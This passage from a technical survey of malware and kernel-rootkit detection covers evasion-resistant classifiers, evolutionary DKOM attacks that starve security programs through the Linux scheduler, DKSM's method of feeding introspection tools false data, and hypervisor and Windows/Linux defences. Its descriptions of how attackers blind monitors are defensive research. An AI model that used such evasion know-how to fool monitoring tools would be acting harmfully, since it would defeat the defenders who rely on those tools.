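| Simulated attacker must leave conserved features alone | 87% | 100% |
| EvadeML itself | 96% | 98% |

Classifiers trained on EvadeML seem to do about as well as those trained with the conserved features fixed, or better, until the attack changes. Against MalGAN, which only adds features, most of the classifiers trained on EvadeML caught nothing, while the others caught everything. The version of PDFRate trained with those features fixed also resisted the keyword attack 98% of the time, although that attack had defeated the conserved features. The training had evidently made the classifier rely on other features too.

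### Recent work on malware features

Gimenez and colleagues concluded in 2025 that looking for features attackers cannot change is futile in static analysis of Windows malware, because adding content to a file changes almost everything a detector measures. They selected features for their monotone classifiers both by hand and automatically. The automatic method used 1,033 evasive samples and kept only the EMBER features whose values never fell when an attack altered the file.

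An ordinary random forest trained on the selected features resisted 100% of the test attacks, up from 81.0% with all the features, and the area under its ROC curve fell only from 96.2% to 95.2%. The hand-picked features had caused a much larger loss for monotone classifiers. But the evasive samples used for selection and the attacks used for testing came from the same software package. A new kind of change could lower a feature that had never fallen before, and a random forest has no guarantee of resisting evasion even when the features behave as expected.

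Another of their methods combines features that are individually weak. If an attacker can replace one system function with an equivalent one, the count of each function changes but their total stays the same. The detector ERDALT learns such totals from examples of attacks. It resisted 96.0% of attacks with an area under the curve of 93.0%. Its guarantee holds only if the defender knows every effect the attacker's changes can have on the features.

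*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) makes nearly the opposite assumption, treating only 17 of 2,381 static features as changeable without breaking the program or its file format. That may be reasonable for features an attacker can set directly, but it leaves out the side effects that Gimenez and colleagues had in mind. A defender should be wary of assuming the other 2,364 are safe, since any robustness measured that way disappears if an attacker can change them indirectly.

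*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) divides the 2,381 features into groups of about 50 and trains a classifier on inputs with random groups removed and noise added to a tenth of the remaining features. This should make the verdict depend less on any one group, and it does not require deciding which features are safe. Gimenez and colleagues object that earlier guarantees based on random noise cover only small changes, whereas a malware author can change a file as much as they like as long as it still works.

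A program's behaviour may be harder to change than its file's appearance. *Trident* (2026) makes this case for rules based on behaviour, such as how malware arranges to survive a restart. In one example, a file came from a malware family that appeared four months after a static classifier was trained. The classifier scored the file 0.36, where 1 is certain malware, and labelled it benign, but several behavioural rules caught it because older families had behaved similarly. The example concerns malware that changes over time and does not test the rules against an attacker who has read them. Such an attacker would need another way to survive a restart. That takes more work than padding a file, but it need not break anything, whereas damaging a record the kernel depends on would.

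## Tampering spread over time, and protecting kernel data from unauthorised writes

Cross-view comparisons, learned invariants and signatures check kernel memory at one moment for something wrong, such as a process record missing from a list. *Subverting Operating System Properties through Evolutionary DKOM Attacks* (Graziano, Flore and colleagues, 2016) describes a form of DKOM that may leave nothing wrong at any one moment.

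Discrete DKOM, the familiar kind, needs only a single change to kernel data. In evolutionary DKOM, the attacker keeps changing the data to steer how it develops over time. When the changes stop, the system returns to normal.

### Clean snapshots of an unfair scheduler

Suppose programs A, B and C share one processor and are always ready to run. The scheduler should give them equal turns. The table shows which program runs in each turn.

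| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean system | A | B | C | A | B | C |
| After tampering | A | B | A | B | A | B |

After tampering, C never runs, but its record is intact and is on both the reporting list and the scheduler's list, so S − R is empty. Every snapshot shows A or B running while the other two wait, and each of these snapshots also occurs on the clean system.

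With sₜ for the kernel's state at time t, an invariant like Gibraltar's is a test I(sₜ) on one state. An evolutionary attack can pass that test at every t and still violate a property of the whole sequence,

P(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

which in this example is that every waiting program eventually gets a turn. A detector could combine snapshots to check this. If C should be running a third of the time, the chance that 20 independent snapshots all miss it is (2/3)²⁰, or 0.03%. The detector would also have to know that C was ready to run throughout, because a program waiting for a key press gets no turns either.

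Graziano and colleagues tested the idea on the Linux scheduler. They stopped an intrusion detection program on a router, and it raised no alert for a network attack that it had caught earlier. Linux still reported the program as running. They also stopped a program that monitored files for changes, and it missed a change to one of them. A learned detector stopped this way would give no verdicts, even though it would receive no false data.

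Spreading the tampering over time requires the attacker's code to keep running. The hardware counters that Singh and colleagues used missed ordinary DKOM but might register the repeated changes, though neither study tested this. Graziano and colleagues expected a capable attacker to conceal the code, so they designed their detector to look for the effect on the scheduler instead.

### A monitor that times the waiting

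The detector runs in a hypervisor. Graziano and colleagues assumed that the attacker could run code in the kernel and modify its dynamic data, but could not alter the kernel's existing code or attack the hypervisor.

The first of its two parts, the Task Tracer, keeps a separate record of every program and kernel thread. The hypervisor intercepts the kernel functions that create and end them, and the functions that add them to the scheduler's queue or remove them. The Task Tracer starts timing a program when it joins the queue and stops when it leaves. A program waiting for a disk is not in the queue, so it cannot cause a false alarm.

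The second part, the Periodic Monitor, goes through this record at intervals. If program p joined the queue at time aₚ and is still waiting at time t, the monitor raises an alarm when

t − aₚ > τ

where τ is the longest acceptable wait. Graziano and colleagues set τ to 40 milliseconds after a short training period. If each turn in the example lasted 10 milliseconds, C would normally wait for 20 milliseconds, but after tampering it would exceed the limit during the fifth turn.

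The monitor detected the attacks on both security programs and on some kernel threads that the researchers created for the test. During an hour of browsing, reading and editing, time spent in the hypervisor never exceeded 5% of time spent in the operating system. It reached 9% in an 80-minute stress test that constantly created and ended processes. The researchers also ran the monitor on their work computers for a week and saw no false alarms.

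These results show that the monitor works against the attack it was built for. Graziano and colleagues had never seen a scheduler attack outside their own experiments, so they had no others to test. The trial for false alarms was also short. A week without one on a single computer is compatible with a true rate of up to about three a week.

The right threshold depends on how busy the machine is. If n programs take turns of length g on one processor, each waits about (n − 1)g between turns. With turns of 3 milliseconds, each of 15 programs would wait about 42 milliseconds, which would set off the alarm without any attack. A busy server might need a higher threshold, which would miss shorter interruptions.

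The monitor also protects only one property. Graziano and colleagues suggest that an attacker could interfere with how the kernel chooses which memory to move to disk, a choice based on records of how often programs use each part of memory. Timing the scheduler's queue would not detect this interference. To detect it, a monitor would have to track memory use and reproduce the kernel's rule for choosing.

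Watching general hardware events would not replace these separate monitors. Existing hypervisor tools discover a process when the processor switches to its memory, so they miss a process that never runs. The scheduler monitor therefore has to intercept specific Linux functions, and its developers would have to adapt it if those functions changed.

### When the layout itself is false

Some detectors read a virtual machine's memory from a hypervisor, outside the virtual machine, which researchers call introspection. Like Gibraltar, these detectors need a description of where the kernel stores each kind of information.

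*DKSM* (Bahram, Jiang and colleagues, 2010) pointed out that a detector's description of the kernel's data layout is correct only while the kernel follows that layout. An attacker who controls the kernel's code can make it store the real information elsewhere. The detector then reads the location given in its description and finds a normal-looking value that the kernel no longer uses. The paper calls this trust inversion, because the detector is meant to check an untrusted kernel but trusts that kernel to follow its own data layout.

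They distinguish the machine's state as it appears to programs inside it, as it appears to the outside tool, and as it actually is. Cross-view detection often compares the first two. If the attacker controls both, the two views can match even when they are false.

In a test on Ubuntu Linux, the attack made an introspection tool called XenAccess report process numbers that followed the Fibonacci sequence, while tools inside the machine still showed the real ones. In a second test, it falsified the list of loaded kernel modules (code added to a running kernel) both in XenAccess and inside the machine. In a third, it hid a network connection from XenAccess. The attack reduced a web server's throughput by 2.7%, but results varied by up to 5% between runs, so a defender would be unlikely to notice the slowdown.

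The version of the attack that Bahram and colleagues tested altered the kernel's code, which DKOM does not do, and they acknowledged that checking the code would expose the attack. They thought stealthier versions were possible but did not test any.

They proposed two defences. In the first, an introspection tool starts from the few data structures that the processor uses, whose meaning the hardware fixes, and works outwards. The second is control-flow integrity, which guarantees that the kernel's execution follows only intended paths. They knew of no working system that guaranteed this for a whole kernel.

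Many methods for inspecting kernel data therefore depend on a separate defence of kernel code. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues' robust signatures, for example, assume that the attacker cannot alter existing code. Windows provides such a defence through memory integrity, which approves kernel code in an environment protected by the hypervisor, so even a compromised kernel cannot run unapproved code. Microsoft turns the feature on by default for new Windows 11 installations on suitable hardware. Help Net Security's *Windows memory integrity switches on automatically for eligible devices in October 2026* reports an extension to more computers, except those where a user or administrator has already disabled the feature.

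Memory integrity restricts which code can run but leaves most kernel data writable. Microsoft's *Enable virtualization-based protection of code integrity* warns that it slows older processors more than newer ones, can be incompatible with some drivers and, in rare cases, can prevent a computer from starting. Microsoft has also found that it may slow some gaming computers.

### Deciding which code may write

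A hypervisor could prevent tampering with data by checking every write to kernel memory. Graziano and colleagues considered this the only general defence against evolutionary DKOM available in 2016. A monitor would need a rule

allow(w, d)

that states whether code w may change data d. It would stop a forbidden write before the write took effect, so it would not need to recognise the resulting state or reproduce the scheduler's behaviour.

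Protecting kernel data from unauthorised writes can slow the system, because hypervisors normally protect memory in whole pages, often 4,096 bytes long. If a page contains one sensitive value of 8 bytes and the kernel writes equally often to every part of the page, 511 of every 512 interruptions are for data that didn't need protection. Srivastava and Giffin's 2012 system, Sentry, reduced these unnecessary interruptions by moving the sensitive parts of kernel records into separate regions of memory. Graziano and colleagues still list high performance overhead among its drawbacks.

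*Detect Kernel-Mode Rootkits via Real Time Logging & Controlling Memory Access*, by Tanda and Korkin (2017), describes a hypervisor for Windows 10 called MemoryMonRWX. For each tracked access, it records the address of the responsible code, the address of the memory involved, and whether the access was a read, write or execution. The user chooses which address ranges to track, and memory outside them gets no protection. The slowdown was about 10%.

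Such a log identifies the code that made a write, but the defender also needs to know whether the write was legitimate. The kernel has a function that removes a process from the reporting list when the process ends. Allowing only this function to change the list would stop a rootkit's own code from changing it. But the function acts on requests from other code, and the monitor cannot distinguish writes that result from proper requests from those that result from malicious ones. This is a confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program misuses its authority on behalf of someone else. Graziano and colleagues describe reliable attribution of writes in a compromised system as an open problem.

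The monitor cannot trust the whole kernel, because drivers from many companies run with the same privilege. It also cannot easily treat all driver writes as unauthorised, since some drivers legitimately change kernel data. A precise rule would need a list of legitimate writers for each kind of data, and the list would need revision whenever Windows, Linux or a driver changed.

Rules for protecting data are hard to write even for a small, well-documented set of targets. Windows uses its hypervisor to control access to model-specific registers, which are processor settings that only kernel code can change. The hypervisor allows access to registers known to be safe and blocks access to unknown ones. Microsoft's *Virtualization Based Security System Resource Protections* warns that nobody can predict how a blocked request will affect the software that made it. Ordinary kernel data include far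 more targets, and many change constantly.

### Making selected data read-only

If no code needs to write to a piece of kernel data, a defence does not have to decide which code is allowed to. Microsoft's *Introducing Kernel Data Protection* (2020) describes how to use the hypervisor to make chosen kernel data read-only.

When a program or the kernel uses a memory address, the processor translates it in two steps. The kernel's own tables convert it to an intermediate address, and the hypervisor's tables convert that to a location in physical memory. A write succeeds only if the permissions in both sets of tables allow it. A kernel rootkit can change the permissions in the first set but has no access to the second. Kernel Data Protection puts its write restriction in the second set, which is controlled by a secure kernel that runs separately from the ordinary one.

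A driver can use the feature in two ways. Static protection makes a whole section of the driver's data read-only after the driver has filled it in. By default, Windows then cannot unload the driver, and trying to do so crashes the system. Dynamic protection provides new memory that the driver can fill only once. By default, the driver can neither change this memory nor release it.

Windows uses the feature to protect the policy that decides which kernel code may run. Without this protection, an attacker could use a flawed but properly signed driver to change the policy and then load an unsigned driver. Windows also protects a variable that ensures a security component accepts only one connection. The system sets both values once and then only reads them.

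The process list and the scheduler's queues have to keep changing, so the hypervisor cannot make them read-only. These are the data that attackers change in classic DKOM and in the scheduler attack.

Some of the descriptive values that Prakash and colleagues falsified might be better candidates for write protection, if the kernel sets them once when a process starts. The kernel would still have to release the memory when the process ended. Microsoft offers options that allow protected memory to be released or changed, partly for data allocated to each process, but says that they reduce the protection.

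Microsoft's article includes no measurements of slowdown. Microsoft expects some security components to run faster because they no longer have to keep rechecking protected values. The drawbacks the article describes are memory that the system can't reuse and drivers that it can't unload.

The 2020 design protected the contents of physical memory but did not directly control the first step of address translation, which determines where the kernel looks for its data. The secure kernel checked only periodically that protected addresses still mapped to the correct physical memory. Microsoft's current documentation for Windows 11 describes Hypervisor-enforced Paging Translation, which protects these translations for critical system data. It does not make data that Windows leaves unprotected read-only.

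*Kernel Self-Protection*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, recommends a similar division of data. It advises developers to mark values that never change as constants, and to mark values set only at startup so that they become read-only afterwards. Rarely updated values need another mechanism, because the kernel must be able to lift the protection temporarily. These protections use the kernel's own memory permissions, so they are weaker than a hypervisor's against an attacker who already has full control of the kernel.

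### Periodic checks in Windows and Linux

For data that must stay writable, an operating system can look for improper changes after they happen. Windows checks its own kernel and halts the computer if it finds corruption. Microsoft's *Bug check 0x109 critical structure corruption* lists the kinds of corruption that such a crash can report, including altered kernel functions, driver records and processor settings, changes to the list of loaded modules, and four types of process-list corruption.

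The process-list entries show that Windows checks for at least some of the tampering involved in DKOM. The list omits how the four types differ and how often the checks run, so it cannot be used to estimate a detection rate. If a defender checks at fixed intervals of T, a change that stays in place goes unnoticed for T/2 on average. A change that begins at a random moment and lasts for a time d, shorter than T, is present at a check with probability d/T. With checks every 10 minutes, a one-minute change would have a 10% chance of detection.

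Halting the computer limits what an intruder can do next, but it also interrupts legitimate work. The crash does not prove that anyone attacked the system, since Microsoft lists faulty memory, a badly written driver and a debugging mistake among the possible causes. Tanda and Korkin raise a more basic objection, that these checks run in the same environment as a kernel rootkit and are therefore open to attack. They designed MemoryMonRWX to protect important kernel memory even when the Windows checks no longer work.

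Linux users can add similar checks with Linux Kernel Runtime Guard (LKRG). In *Linux Kernel Runtime Guard (LKRG) 1.0*, a 2025 conference talk, the maintainer known as Solar Designer explains that LKRG checks the code of the kernel and its modules, including LKRG's own code. It also checks some processor settings, some of the kernel's global data and the kernel's records of running processes. Version 1.0.1, which Solar Designer released in April 2026, works with Linux versions up to 7.0.

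LKRG focuses particularly on credentials, the kernel's records of what each process has permission to do. Changing these records to gain privileges is another classic use of DKOM. LKRG tries to detect such a change before the kernel grants access based on it. Solar Designer explains that, depending on its configuration, LKRG then logs the event, ends the responsible process or takes other action. This can be less disruptive than halting the whole machine, although ending an important process by mistake would also be disruptive.

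LKRG does not make the data it checks read-only. It is a kernel module, so it shares the weakness that Tanda and Korkin identified in the Windows checks. Its process checks do not establish that the scheduler treats processes fairly, because that requires a record of behaviour over time.

### Limits on which drivers may load

Attackers often gain the write access that DKOM requires through drivers, so Windows restricts which drivers it will load. Waxman (March 2026) announced in *Advancing Windows driver security* that Windows would no longer trust by default drivers signed under an older programme known as cross-signing.

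The change came with the April 2026 security update. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, a computer enforcing the policy loads a kernel driver only if it has passed Microsoft's certification process or is an older driver on a list of reputable exceptions. The policy does not restrict ordinary programs.

Enforcement begins only after an evaluation period of at least 100 hours of active use, in which the computer must restart three times, or twice if it runs Windows Server. During this period, Windows records drivers that break the policy but still loads them, and each violation resets both counts to zero. A computer that regularly depends on an uncertified driver may therefore remain in evaluation indefinitely, which avoids breaking the owner's equipment but leaves the computer without the protection.

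Once enforcement begins, blocking a driver can stop a printer, network adapter or application from working. Microsoft provides no way to exempt a single driver, so the owner has to find a certified version or give up the policy.

A certified driver can still have an exploitable flaw, so Windows also has a blocklist of drivers with known vulnerabilities or malicious behaviour. The blocklist has been on by default since the Windows 11 2022 update. Microsoft updates it with each major Windows release, typically once or twice a year, and offers newer versions as optional updates. Microsoft recommends that organisations allow only approved drivers where they can, because a blocklist may not include every driver with a known flaw.

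Microsoft deliberately leaves some drivers it knows to be vulnerable off the standard blocklist while manufacturers move their customers to corrected versions, because blocking a driver too soon can disable a device or crash the computer. In the meantime, those drivers can still load on computers that use the standard list. Administrators can install the fuller published list, but Microsoft advises them to test it first without enforcement to see which of their drivers it would block.
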